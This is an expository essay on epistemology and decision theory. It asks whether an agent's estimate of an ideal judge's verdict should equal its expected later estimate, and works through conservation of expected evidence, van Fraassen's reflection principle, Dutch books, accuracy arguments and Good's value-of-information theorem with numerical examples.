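# Should an estimate of an ideal judge's verdict equal the expected later estimate?

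## What is being estimated, and what exactly is the question?

An ideal judge is a hypothetical evaluator who has all the relevant facts about an action and reasons about them without mistakes. Philosophers have used the idea to explain what makes an action right, and artificial intelligence researchers have used a more modest version to describe how a machine might choose what to do. No real agent has the ideal judge's knowledge, so an agent that wants the judge's verdict has to estimate it, and the estimate will change as the agent reads more and thinks longer. Suppose an agent thinks today that there is a 60% chance the judge would approve of an action. The question is whether 60% should also be the average of the estimates it might hold tomorrow, once it knows more, or whether it can reasonably hold 60% today while expecting, on average, to hold 70% tomorrow.

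### The judge

Roderick Firth gave the ideal judge its best-known modern form in 1952 and called it the ideal observer. On his account, as Ben-Moshe summarizes it in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, to call an action right is to claim that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. Firth's observer knows every non-ethical fact and can picture them all vividly. Firth conceded that any plausible description of such a being would be "a partial description of God". The observer also has no interests of its own and no emotions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), and many writers add that it never makes an error of inference. R. M. Hare's version, the archangel, has "superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses".

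Critics have doubted that a being without feelings could judge well. A defender can make the observer compassionate and wise, but C. D. Broad pointed out that the definition becomes circular if the ideal observer is simply whoever always judges correctly. A circular definition also makes the observer's verdict harder to estimate. An agent can gather evidence about what a fully informed and impartial evaluator would think of a broken promise, but it has much less to go on if it knows only that the judge is right.

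Let V be the ideal judge's verdict on a particular action, with V = 1 for approval, V = 0 for disapproval, and a number in between for approval with reservations. V is fixed, so when the agent learns something, only the agent's estimate of V changes. It does not matter here whether the judge's approval makes the action right, as Firth's followers hold, or is only good evidence that the action is right, as a moral realist might prefer, because in both cases there is a verdict that the agent does not know.

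The same structure appeared in AI research in the 2010s, when Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems behave as their users intend, proposed an "approval-directed agent". The agent considers each possible action, estimates how a particular human overseer would rate it after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer is an ordinary person with a few hours to think, far from Firth's near-divine judge, but the agent likewise needs the verdict of an evaluation that nobody has carried out. In *Act-based approval-directed agents for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes (2026) points out that a working system might need billions or trillions of these evaluations, more than anyone could carry out, so a learned substitute has to provide the ratings, and these may differ from the real person's. Byrnes rejects the training methods that Christiano hoped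 would produce such agents, but thinks the underlying idea may have some merit.

The scale for V needs to be chosen carefully because an agent of this kind acts on the number. In Christiano's example, the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, while the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and the agent drives. If the overseer instead gives 0.995 to a needless detour, 1 to a needed one, and 0 to driving into the river, the detour has the higher expected rating, at just over 0.995. The agent's beliefs about the bridge are the same in both cases. The choice of V is therefore a separate question from the quality of the estimates, and a bad choice can produce bad actions even when the estimates are good.

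### Why the agent has to estimate

An agent may fall short of the judge because it lacks facts. For example, it has paid a supplier early from a client's account and does not know whether the client had asked for payments to wait until the end of the month. Or it may have all the facts but not have had time to work out what they imply. For example, the client's instructions run to four hundred pages and the agent has them all in memory, but it has not yet put together clauses 12, 87 and 301, which jointly forbid the payment. This uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows is called logical uncertainty, and more thinking could remove it without new information. Standard probability theory can represent missing facts but not missing deductions, because it assigns probability 1 to whatever follows from what the agent is certain of.

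Some philosophers think we differ too much from an ideal observer for our estimates of its reactions to mean anything. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, describing worries he finds behind Hume's ethics, wrote that we cannot even begin to anticipate how such an observer would react, because we don't know the subtle and long-term effects its reaction would depend on. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replies that we can predict a reaction without sharing the standpoint it comes from, just as we can predict what a bat will do without having echolocation. An ideal observer might in principle judge a white lie by the weather on a distant planet, but nobody has given a reason to think so, and in ordinary cases people can find out the facts that matter. Kawall grants that in some complex cases we lack crucial information and will get the verdict wrong.

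Kawall's reply seems right for cases such as torture, where hardly anyone doubts the verdict, but it is less reassuring for the cases in which an agent would want an estimate at all. Even if Sayre-McCord's worry is correct, an agent with no insight into the judge can still start from a rough figure, and we can still ask how that figure should relate to the next. Kawall also holds that our judgements come to mirror the ideal observer's as we gain relevant knowledge and notice our biases. This describes where the estimates end up, but doesn't settle how they should change along the way. An agent whose estimates always start too low and rise steadily to the correct verdict would fit Kawall's description, even though anyone who had watched it for a while could have predicted the direction of its next revision.

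### Credences, expected values and one document

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes Richard Jeffrey's way of thinking of a credence in a proposition as an estimate of its truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. If the judge's verdict V can only be 1 (approval) or 0, the agent's estimate of V equals its credence that the judge would approve.

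The expected value of a quantity is the average of its possible values, with each value weighted by its probability. Write P_t for the agent's credences at time t and E_t[V] for the expected value of V that they give. For a verdict of plain approval or disapproval,

E_t[V] = 1 × P_t(V = 1) + 0 × P_t(V = 0) = P_t(V = 1).

With a graded verdict, the estimate is the same weighted average taken over more values, so an estimate of 0.60 can describe different situations. An agent may be sure that the judge would give 0.60, in which case it has nothing left to find out about V. Or it may think full approval is somewhat more likely than full disapproval, and still not know which the judge would give.

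The conditional probability of A given D, written P(A | D), is the probability of A among the possibilities in which D holds, which equals P(A and D) divided by P(D). Conditionalization is the rule that when an agent learns D and nothing else, its new credence in A should be its old credence in A given D. The agent drops every possibility that D rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest by a common factor so that they sum to 1. The "nothing else" condition matters because an agent that reads a favourable letter may also have learned that somebody chose to show it that letter, and then the choice is part of the evidence.

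Now the early payment again. Before looking any further, the agent's estimate that the ideal judge would approve is E_0[V] = 0.60. There is one document in the client's file that it has not read. If the judge would approve, the document is favourable to the payment with probability 0.8; if the judge would disapprove, it is favourable with probability 0.3. Multiplying these figures by the agent's credences in the two verdicts gives the probability of each combination:

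| | Document favourable | Document unfavourable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge would approve | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Judge would disapprove | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

If the document turns out to be favourable, only the left-hand column remains possible, and the new estimate is the approving share of it:

P(V = 1 | favourable) = 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80.

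If it turns out to be unfavourable, the same step in the other column gives

P(V = 1 | unfavourable) = 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.30.

The table applies Bayes' rule. The new estimates of 0.80 and 0.30 match the document's own 0.8 and 0.3 only because the probability that the document is favourable, 0.60, happens to equal the agent's starting estimate. Had the agent started at 0.20, the same document would have been favourable with probability 0.40, and the new estimate would have been 0.40 if it was favourable and about 0.07 if it was not.

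### The question in symbols

From where the agent stands at time 0, its later estimate E_1[V] is itself an unknown quantity. It will be 0.80 or 0.30, depending on the document. The agent can therefore take the expected value of it, as it would for tomorrow's temperature, and the question is whether the following should hold:

E_0[E_1[V]] = E_0[V].

The left side is the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by the agent's present credences about which it will hold. The right side is the present estimate. In the example, the left side is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.60, which equals the right side. It is disputed whether every agent must satisfy this equality to be rational, and under what assumptions this can be proved.

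The equality allows the estimate to move far from 0.60, and it allows the agent to know which direction is more likely. In the example, the estimate changes whatever happens, rising by 0.20 with probability 0.60 and falling by 0.30 with probability 0.40. An agent that said "I'll probably be more confident after reading this" would be correct and would not violate the equality, which requires only that the average change, weighted by probability, be zero.

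An agent that goes on learning produces a whole sequence of estimates. The sequence has the martingale property if, at every point, the expected next estimate, given everything the agent knows so far, is the present one:

E_t[E_{t+1}[V]] = E_t[V].

Suppose the first document was favourable and raised the estimate to 0.80, and the file holds a second document that is just as informative as the first and independent of it given the verdict. The second document will be favourable with probability 0.70, which would raise the estimate to about 0.91, or unfavourable with probability 0.30, which would lower it to about 0.53. The weighted average is 0.80, the same as the current estimate. The calculation no longer uses the starting figure of 0.60, so the agent has no reason to move back towards it.

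### Whose average?

The word "expected" hides an ambiguity, and two people can disagree about whether an agent meets the requirement while both doing their sums correctly. On the subjective reading, the probabilities in the average are the agent's own. The agent meets the requirement if, by its own lights, it cannot predict a net revision up or down. On the objective reading, the average is a frequency that an outside statistician could check: collect many cases in which the agent gave an estimate, let it learn more, record each revision, and see whether the revisions average zero. (The labels have nothing to do with the parties known as subjective and objective Bayesians, who disagree about which starting credences an agent may have.)

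An agent can pass on one reading and fail on the other. Suppose a statistician gathers a thousand cases like the early payment, in all of which the agent began at 0.60, but the ideal judge would approve in only 30% of them. As the agent believes, the probability of a favourable document is 0.8 if the judge would approve and 0.3 if not. Then 45% of the documents are favourable, since 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45, and the later estimates average 0.45 × 0.80 + 0.55 × 0.30 = 0.525. The agent's estimates therefore fall by 0.075 on average. Chance would typically shift an average over a thousand such cases by less than 0.01, so it doesn't explain the fall. Yet the agent's own expected revision was zero in every case. Its estimates were consistent, but they started too high, and the documents moved them closer to the true rate on average.

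The reverse can also happen. An agent might assign probability 0.70 to a favourable document while its other credences imply 0.60. It then expects its estimate to rise by 0.05, so it fails on the subjective reading. But if 60% of documents are in fact favourable, the statistician finds no drift.

To apply the objective reading, a statistician has to decide which cases to average together. Revisions may cancel overall because they average +0.10 for payments and −0.10 for refunds, and an agent that can tell a payment from a refund could have foreseen both. The average revision therefore has to be zero within every group of cases that the agent could have identified at the time. Groups it could not have identified do not count, because the agent is not at fault if someone who has already read the document can predict the revision. An average of zero also does not show that the estimates are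 accurate. An agent that answered 0.60 in all thousand cases and never opened a document would show no drift, even if the judge approved in only 30% of them.

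## Why should today's estimate equal the expected later estimate?

The equality is a theorem with a short proof for an agent that knows what it might learn and will conditionalize on whatever it finds. But many agents don't know what sort of thing they will learn, or will only think for a while, and for them the equality needs another defence. Philosophers have argued that an agent who violates it would lose certain bets, give up accuracy, and have reason to refuse free information.

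### The proof

Suppose the agent is about to learn which of the propositions D_1, ..., D_n is true. The propositions form a partition, which means that exactly one of them is true in every possibility the agent has left open. In the example of the early payment there are two: the unread document is favourable, or it is unfavourable. The agent knows that it will learn the true one and nothing else, and that it will conditionalize. If it learns D_i, its estimate of a plain yes-or-no verdict will be

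P_0(V = 1 | D_i) = P_0(V = 1 and D_i) / P_0(D_i).

To get the expected later estimate, multiply each possible estimate by the probability that the agent will end up with it, which is P_0(D_i), and add the results. The multiplication cancels the division:

E_0[E_1[V]] = Σ P_0(D_i) × P_0(V = 1 | D_i) = Σ P_0(V = 1 and D_i) = P_0(V = 1) = E_0[V].

The sum equals P_0(V = 1) because each possibility in which the judge approves belongs to exactly one part of the partition. In the example, the terms for the two documents the agent might find are 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.48 and 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12, which add up to the agent's initial estimate of 0.60.

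The same reasoning applies to each further document, so today's estimate also equals the expected estimate after the tenth document or the hundredth. *In Defense of Reflection* (Huttegger 2013) gives the general version, which covers infinitely many possible findings and any quantity with a finite expected value. But all the probabilities in the proof are the agent's own, so the theorem concerns only the subjective reading of "expected".

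### Conservation of expected evidence

Yudkowsky (2007) gave the theorem its name in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* and illustrated it with the witch trials. Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard many condemned witches' confessions, complained in 1631 that the courts took everything as proof of guilt. They counted a wicked life against the accused, but also a good one, because witches supposedly pretended to be virtuous. Fear in prison was proof, and so was calm, because witches supposedly put on a bold front. Spee could see this pattern because he had heard so many confessions. Someone who followed a single trial would have heard only that the prisoner was afraid, and that a witch would be expected to be afraid.

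Suppose an inquisitor has a credence of 0.30 that a prisoner is a witch, and thinks she is equally likely to be calm or afraid. If her fear would raise his credence to 0.50, her calm must lower it to 0.10. If either reaction would raise it to 0.50, he doesn't need to observe her, and his credence should already be 0.50 or, more sensibly, should stay at 0.30 whatever she does. He can consistently treat some kinds of calm as suspicious, but then other behaviour must count in her favour.

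A rise and a fall in credence needn't be equally likely. An agent with a credence of 0.95 might give itself a 90% chance of rising to 0.98. Its credence must then fall to 0.68 the other 10% of the time, since 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.1 × 0.27. A confident agent should therefore expect most new evidence to strengthen its belief slightly and a small share to weaken it a lot. Yudkowsky concludes that one can look for evidence to test a belief but cannot plan a search that will, on average, confirm it.

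### Van Fraassen's reflection principle

Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, proposed a requirement in "Belief and the Will" (1984) that makes no mention of conditionalization. Write P_1(A) for the agent's later credence in a proposition A. The reflection principle requires that

P_0(A | P_1(A) = r) = r

for every value r that the agent gives some positive probability of reaching. On the supposition that it will be 80% confident tomorrow that the judge would approve, the agent should be 80% confident today. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, reports a helpful way of reading this, due to Haim Gaifman: the agent treats its later self as an expert, whose opinion it would adopt if it knew what that opinion was.

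The averaged form follows in one step. Multiply both sides by the probability of ending up at r, and add over all the values of r:

P_0(A) = Σ P_0(P_1(A) = r) × r = E_0[P_1(A)].

The averaged equality doesn't imply van Fraassen's principle. Suppose an agent thinks its later credence will be 0.80 with probability 0.6 and 0.30 with probability 0.4. It also thinks the judge would approve in 70% of the cases where its credence is 0.80 and in 45% of the cases where it is 0.30. Its present credence is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.60, which equals its expected later credence, so the averaged equality holds. But the agent violates van Fraassen's principle, because it believes that a later credence of 0.80 would be too high and one of 0.30 too low.

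An agent that satisfies the proof's assumptions also satisfies the conditional form of the principle. The probability of approval is 0.80 given any finding that would bring the agent's estimate to 0.80, so it is also 0.80 given only that the agent will make one of those findings. Van Fraassen's principle is stronger, because it covers later credences however the agent arrives at them.

Others had stated a similar idea before him. The statistician Michael Goldstein published "The Prevision of a Prevision" in 1983; "prevision" is Bruno de Finetti's word for an expected value. According to Huttegger, Goldstein's argument is more general than van Fraassen's and covers estimates of quantities as well as credences in propositions, so it is the closer precedent for an estimate of V. Spohn had proposed a nearly equivalent principle in 1978, and he thinks the idea is already implicit in de Finetti's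 work of the 1930s.

### A Dutch book

Van Fraassen supported his principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent finds individually acceptable but that together guarantee it a loss. Let A be the proposition that the ideal judge would approve of the early payment, and R the proposition that the agent's credence in A tomorrow will be 0.8. Suppose that today the agent has P(R) = 0.5 and P(A | R) = 0.6. Reflection requires P(A | R) = 0.8.

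A trader who knows all this proposes some deals. A ticket on A pays its holder 1 if the judge would approve and nothing otherwise.

- Today the agent sells the trader a ticket on A for 0.6, on the condition that the sale lapses unless R turns out to be true. The price is fair by the agent's lights, because it thinks the ticket is worth 0.6 if R is true.
- Also today, the agent takes a side bet that pays it 0.1 if R is true and costs it 0.1 if R is false. With P(R) = 0.5, that is fair too.
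- Tomorrow, if R is true, the agent buys the ticket back for 0.8. Its credence in A is then 0.8, so it again considers the price fair.

| | R is true | R is false |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the ticket | +0.6 | 0 |
| Buying the ticket back | −0.8 | 0 |
| Side bet | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The agent loses 0.1 whatever happens. Nobody has to find out what the judge would say, because the agent has the ticket back in one column and the sale has lapsed in the other. The loss is the difference between 0.8 and 0.6, multiplied by the probability of R. If the difference had the opposite sign, the trader would reverse all the deals.

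It is less clear what an agent should conclude from this. The philosopher David Lewis had used a book of the same form to argue for conditionalization, and many philosophers who liked his argument didn't want to accept reflection along with it. David Christensen and William Talbott raised this tension in 1991 papers, pointing to agents who expect a drug or a memory lapse to spoil their later credences and who would be foolish to adopt those credences in advance. Such critics can accept the arithmetic in the table but deny that the loss shows anything wrong with the agent's credences today.

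A trader can cause a similar loss to two people. If one colleague has a credence of 0.6 in A and another has 0.8, the trader can buy a ticket from the first at 0.6, sell it to the second at 0.8, and make 0.2. It doesn't follow that either colleague is irrational. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, argues that when we judge rationality, we should treat one person's earlier and later selves much as we treat two different people. If he is right, a loss shared between today's agent and tomorrow's is no stronger a sign of irrationality than a loss shared between colleagues. Today's agent needs a reason to regard tomorrow's as better informed, and the betting argument doesn't supply one.

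Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, disputes the table because the loss is certain only if the trader always finds out what the agent's credence is tomorrow. Suppose R is true but the trader thinks it is false, so he never offers to sell the ticket back. If the judge would disapprove, the agent keeps the 0.6 from the sale and the 0.1 from the side bet, and comes out 0.7 ahead. Van Fraassen might answer that the agent will know its own credence tomorrow, so it is only fair to let the trader know it too. Rescorla replies that people are often wrong about their own credences. A defence attorney who is nearly sure that his client is guilty may have convinced himself that he thinks otherwise. By contrast, Rescorla argues that an agent that follows a rule other than conditionalization is open to a sure loss even without assuming infallible access to its credences.

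Rescorla's objection seems right about people, but it is weaker against an agent that writes down its estimates, because the trader can read them. This holds only if the agent acts on the estimates it writes down.

Huttegger defends a more modest use of the argument, which he traces to Frank Ramsey. On this view the Dutch book serves to detect an inconsistency, and the money is incidental. The agent has put two prices, 0.6 and 0.8, on what it regards as the same ticket in the same circumstances. It might remove the inconsistency by raising today's P(A | R) to 0.8, or by planning to hold 0.6 tomorrow in the circumstances where it now expects to hold 0.8. Or it might keep both figures because it believes that its judgement will be poor tomorrow, in which case the inconsistency is real and the agent already knows the cause. Huttegger concludes that an agent cannot violate reflection and also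 regard the way it will form its later credences as rational. This claim is much weaker than a demand that every agent obey the principle, but much harder to deny.

Huttegger, drawing on Ian Hacking, also points out that the trader can build the Dutch book only if the agent announces today what its odds will be tomorrow. If the agent just quotes one price today and another tomorrow, the trader cannot arrange the first two deals in advance. The argument therefore concerns what the agent now plans or expects to think, and has little bearing on how it should behave tomorrow. Van Fraassen (1995) later defended reflection without relying on Dutch books.

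### Accuracy

The argument from accuracy does not rely on bets. Suppose an agent is about to read an instrument that will show 1, 2 or 3, and plans to adopt a credence of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 respectively in some proposition. Its current credence is 0.5, but 0.3 would be closer to all three planned credences. In *Williams on Accuracy, Reflection, and Conditionalization*, Pettigrew sets out a proof by the philosopher Robbie Williams that starts from this observation. The proof assumes that an agent's current credences are irrational if some alternative would be closer to all the credences it plans to have.

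That rules out a present credence outside the range of the later ones, but the equality requires more. The agent with the unread document plans to hold 0.80 or 0.30, and a present estimate of 0.70 lies between them even though the expected later estimate is 0.60. The proof therefore considers the agent's credences in several propositions together, including its credence that the document is favourable. Suppose the agent has credence 0.70 in approval and 0.60 in a favourable document. After reading, it will have either 0.80 and 1, or 0.30 and 0. Measured by the sum of squared differences, its present pair is 0.17 from the favourable outcome and 0.52 from the unfavourable one. The pair 0.62 and 0.64 is closer to both, at 0.162 and 0.512, and it satisfies the equality, since 0.64 × 0.80 + 0.36 × 0.30 = 0.62. Williams proves that such an improvement always exists when an agent violates the equality,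 and never when it satisfies it. The result holds for the Bregman divergences, a large family of distance measures of which squared distance is the best known.

Pettigrew doubts the premise that an agent should want its credences to be close to its future ones. If the reason is the natural one, that the agent expects its future credences to be closer to the truth, then Williams's argument may not be needed. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace had already shown in 2006 that agents who judge updating rules by their expected accuracy will prefer conditionalization, and if that argument works, it is enough. Williams replied in a comment on the post that the later credences matter because they are the ideal ones to have on each possible body of evidence, and that being needlessly far from all of them is a sign of irrationality. Pettigrew was not persuaded, because the credences are ideal only relative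 to the agent's own starting assumptions, and he didn't see why getting close to such an ideal should be valuable.

Pettigrew's own version instead evaluates the present credence from the point of view of the possible later selves. In the instrument example, the later self with credence 0.3 is the closest to the present credence of 0.5, but even it expects a squared error of 0.25 from a credence of 0.5 and only 0.21 from 0.3. The selves at 0.1 and 0.2 also prefer 0.3 to 0.5. If an agent takes guidance from its possible later selves when they all agree, it should move away from 0.5. This argument avoids a common objection to Greaves and Wallace's, which is that it evaluates an updating rule using the credences the rule will replace.

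Huttegger takes the agent's present credences as the standard, and his argument applies even when the agent has no list of things it might learn. Skyrms calls this black-box learning. The agent knows that it will end up with some estimate, but cannot say what will bring the estimate about, and may only be going to think about the question. In the Dutch book example, the agent expects to hold 0.8 in circumstances where it now gives A a probability of 0.6. By its present lights, the expected squared error of holding 0.8 there is

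0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.28,

and the expected squared error of holding 0.6 there is

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

So the agent can already see how to improve on its later estimate, by replacing 0.8 with 0.6 whenever it arrives at 0.8. Such a correction is available unless P(A | R) equals the later estimate. Huttegger proves this for estimates of any quantity, again using the Bregman divergences, and the condition he derives is the conditional form of the martingale property.

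This seems the strongest argument for an agent whose only aim is to estimate V well, because it doesn't require a trader or any special preference for one's future opinions. It still requires coherent probabilities, which an agent will generally lack if it hasn't worked out the consequences of what it knows. It also leaves open which figure the agent should change. The agent should raise P(A | R) to 0.8 if the later estimate will be the better one, but plan to correct the later estimate if it will be a mistake.

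### Free information

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent should never turn down free evidence before making a decision. His proof relies mainly on the equality between today's estimate and the expected later estimate. Suppose an agent gains 1 by paying early if the judge would approve, loses 1 if the judge would disapprove, and gets 0 by waiting. If the agent estimates the probability of approval at 0.60, paying has an expected value of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, so an agent that had to decide now would pay.

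If the agent reads the document first and it is favourable, the agent's estimate rises to 0.80 and paying has an expected value of 0.60. If the document is unfavourable, the estimate falls to 0.30, paying has an expected value of −0.40, and the agent waits. Before the agent reads the document, the expected value of reading first and then choosing is 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.36, which is 0.16 more than the expected value of choosing without it.

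The result is general because an agent that reads the document can always ignore it. Paying regardless of the document's contents has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × (−0.40) = 0.20, the same as paying now, because the equality also applies to the value of an action. If the agent is free to change its mind after reading, its expected value is at least as high. The proof assumes that reading does not itself reduce the agent's payoff and that nobody else behaves differently because the agent has read the document.

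An agent that violates reflection can have reason to pay to stay ignorant. The earlier agent has P(R) = 0.5 and P(A | R) = 0.6, but tomorrow its estimate for A will be 0.8 if R is true. Someone will offer it a deal tomorrow that pays 1 if A is true and costs 2 if A is false, and that is void unless R is true. If R is true, the agent will accept, because it will then expect to gain 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Today it thinks the deal is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 if R is true, so it would rather decline now. Since R has an even chance of being false, it would pay up to 0.1 to stop its later self from choosing.

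Whenever the present conditional credence differs from the later one, one can set the stakes of a deal like this so that the two selves disagree about whether to accept it. An agent that would never pay to avoid free learning, whatever the stakes, therefore has to satisfy van Fraassen's reflection principle. This makes sense of Skyrms's view, as Huttegger reports it, that reflection is the mark of genuine learning, because an agent that would pay to keep its later self from deciding does not regard what will happen to it as learning.

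### Conditionalizing and reflecting

Van Fraassen published a proof in 1999 that, under certain conditions, conditionalization and reflection are equivalent. His result applies to an agent's credences together with its plan for updating them, where the plan makes the agent certain of whatever it learns. The proof above shows that a plan to conditionalize satisfies the equality. Conversely, if the equality holds for every proposition, it holds for the compound "the judge would approve and the document is favourable". After an unfavourable document, the agent will give this compound a credence of 0. After a favourable one, it will give the compound the same credence as approval. Its present credence in the compound must therefore equal the probability of a favourable document multiplied by the credence in approval that it plans to adopt after seeing one. Dividing by the probability of a favourable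 document shows that this planned credence is P(V = 1 | favourable), as conditionalization prescribes.

The equality has to hold for every proposition, not just V. Suppose an agent thinks a favourable document has probability 0.6, and plans to move its estimate of V to 0.90 if the document is favourable and to 0.15 if it is unfavourable. Its expected later estimate of V is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60, which equals its present estimate, but it would be overreacting to the document in both cases. The mistake shows up in the proposition that the document is favourable and V is true, for which the agent's present credence is 0.48 and its expected later credence is 0.54.

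Weisberg (2007), in *Conditionalization, Reflection, and Self-Knowledge*, argues that neither conditionalization nor reflection entails the other. Conditionalization is about how an agent responds to what it learns, and reflection is about what it now believes its later credences will be, so an agent that is mistaken about itself can satisfy one and violate the other. Suppose an agent fears it will overreact and go to 0.90 if the document is favourable. Its expected later estimate is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.66, so it violates the equality. The next day it reads a favourable document and goes to 0.80, as conditionalization requires. Another agent might be confident that it will go to 0.80 or 0.30, and so satisfy the equality today, but then violate conditionalization by going to 0.95 when the favourable document arrives.

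To get from conditionalizing to reflecting, an agent needs several further things to be true of it:

- It is certain that it will conditionalize, or it has a definite plan to do so and we ask only about the plan.
- It knows its own present conditional credences, and so knows which estimate each finding would lead to.
- It is certain that what it learns will be one cell of a partition that it can already describe.
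- It has credences about its own later credences, which the conditional form of the principle requires.

To derive conditionalization from the equality, the equality has to hold for all propositions, as in van Fraassen's proof, and the agent has to carry out its plan. Weisberg thinks the assumptions about self-knowledge are poor, and concludes that the two principles are quite independent standards. This doesn't undermine the theorem, because those assumptions are among its premises. But an agent may have always conditionalized in the past without satisfying the equality today, and one that satisfies it today may still handle tomorrow's evidence badly.

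### The equality for the verdict

These arguments require only a quantity that has a definite value in each possibility the agent considers, so they would work equally well for tomorrow's rainfall. They use no facts about the ideal judge. The agent can know how its present estimate should relate to its later one without knowing what makes the judge approve of things, or whether Firth's account of the judge is better than Hare's.

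The quantity can be a graded verdict. Suppose the agent gives the early payment a 0.4 chance of full approval (1), a 0.4 chance of approval with reservations (0.5), and a 0.2 chance of disapproval (0). Its estimate is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60. Suppose also that the document has a 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 chance of being favourable in the three cases, which makes its overall chance 0.56. The estimate will rise to 0.75 if the document is favourable and fall to about 0.41 if it isn't. The average of these two later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.60, the same as today's estimate.

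The agent needs opinions about how documents bear on verdicts. Those opinions, 0.8 and 0.3 in the original example, amount to a rough theory of what the judge cares about. A bad theory will produce bad estimates, but today's estimate will still equal the expected later estimate as long as the agent uses the same theory to predict its revisions and to make them.

V also has to be the same quantity before and after the agent learns something. An ideal judge might disapprove of an agent that pays early without opening the client's file, and approve of one that reads the file, finds nothing against the payment, and then pays. Suppose the agent estimates 0.60 for paying without reading the file and expects to estimate 0.70, on average, for paying after reading it. This doesn't violate the equality, because the estimates are for different actions. The agent would violate it only if it also expected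 its estimate for paying without reading the file to move to 0.70.

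## Which changes in an estimate can be foreseen without any error?

An agent whose estimate equals its expected later estimate can still predict a lot about how that estimate will change. It may be almost certain that the estimate will rise, or that the agent will be surer of the verdict next week than it is today. A short calculation can usually show whether such a prediction is harmless or reveals a mistake.

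### Direction and size

Under conservation of expected evidence, a confident agent should expect frequent small rises and rare large falls in its estimate. If the estimate is 0.90, for example, a 95% chance of rising to 0.94 balances a 5% chance of falling to 0.14.

People can sometimes predict the direction of their next revision. For example, someone who mostly believes a universal law can be as confident that their credence will rise as they are in the law, because only a counterexample would lower it. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Demski, 2019) lists six misreadings of the theorem, and the first is that nobody can predict this direction. That is true when the starting credence is 0.50 and the evidence is equally likely to point either way.

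The rise can continue for a long time. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that a client's file contains a clause forbidding early payment, that the clause is equally likely to be in any of the file's ten parts, and that the judge would approve of the payment if there is no such clause. If the agent finds no clause, its estimate rises from 0.90 to 0.909 after one part, 0.947 after five and 1 after all ten. At each part there is a small chance that it finds the clause and the estimate drops to 0. In nine files out of ten the estimate will only rise, and anyone who saw just one of those files might think the agent was slow to recognise the obvious. A slow agent's estimates would also rise steadily, so a steady rise is some evidence of slowness, but it is weak evidence without the files in which the estimate fell.

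An agent does worse if it starts with a higher estimate in anticipation of the climb. If it says 0.99 at the start of all ten files, it is closer to the verdict in nine of them than an agent that says 0.90. But its average squared error is 0.098, compared with 0.090 for the other agent, because its larger error on the tenth file outweighs its smaller errors on the other nine.

### Finding nothing is also an outcome

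The average has to include every outcome of a search, including finding nothing. Suppose the client sometimes signs a waiver that settles the matter in favour of payment. Half the files in which the judge would approve contain a waiver, and none of the others do. If the agent's estimate starts at 0.60, it has a 30% chance of rising to 1 because the agent finds a waiver. Otherwise the estimate should fall to 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average 0.60, even though no document in the file could prove that the judge would disapprove.

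Demski's phrase for this is "'Yes' only requires the possibility of silence". When he checks whether he is dreaming, he always concludes that he is awake. Having run the check is still good evidence that he is awake, because he hardly ever manages to run it while dreaming.

The more likely silence was anyway, the less it should lower an estimate. Suppose a colleague says the judge would approve, and the agent, whose estimate is now 0.60, asks for a reason. The agent thinks the colleague would give one 20% of the time if right and 10% of the time if wrong. If the colleague gives none, the estimate should fall only to 0.57. Demski thinks people too often treat a claim as false when its author can't explain it, although people can have good grounds that they can't put into words.

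He also warns against the opposite mistake of ignoring a person's arguments because that person was always going to argue for the same side. It is better to compare the arguments with what one expected such a person to be able to produce. He also thinks, with less confidence, that people under pressure to say a particular thing can still say something informative.

### What someone who knows the verdict would expect

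Return to the early payment, where the estimate stands at 0.60 and will go to 0.80 or 0.30 after one document. If the judge would in fact approve, the document is favourable with probability 0.8, and the later estimate averages

0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.70.

If the judge would disapprove, it averages

0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.45.

Someone who already knew the verdict could therefore predict a rise of 0.10 or a fall of 0.15, depending on the verdict. The agent doesn't know the verdict, so it has to weight the two cases by 0.6 and 0.4, which makes its expected later estimate 0.60 again.

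Any informative evidence moves the estimate towards the truth on average. If the judge would approve, the probability of a later estimate r is r / 0.60 times the probability the agent now assigns to it. Estimates above 0.60 are therefore more likely than the agent now thinks, and estimates below 0.60 are less likely. The average rise equals the variance of the later estimate (its average squared distance from 0.60) divided by 0.60. Here the variance is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06, so the average rise is 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.10.

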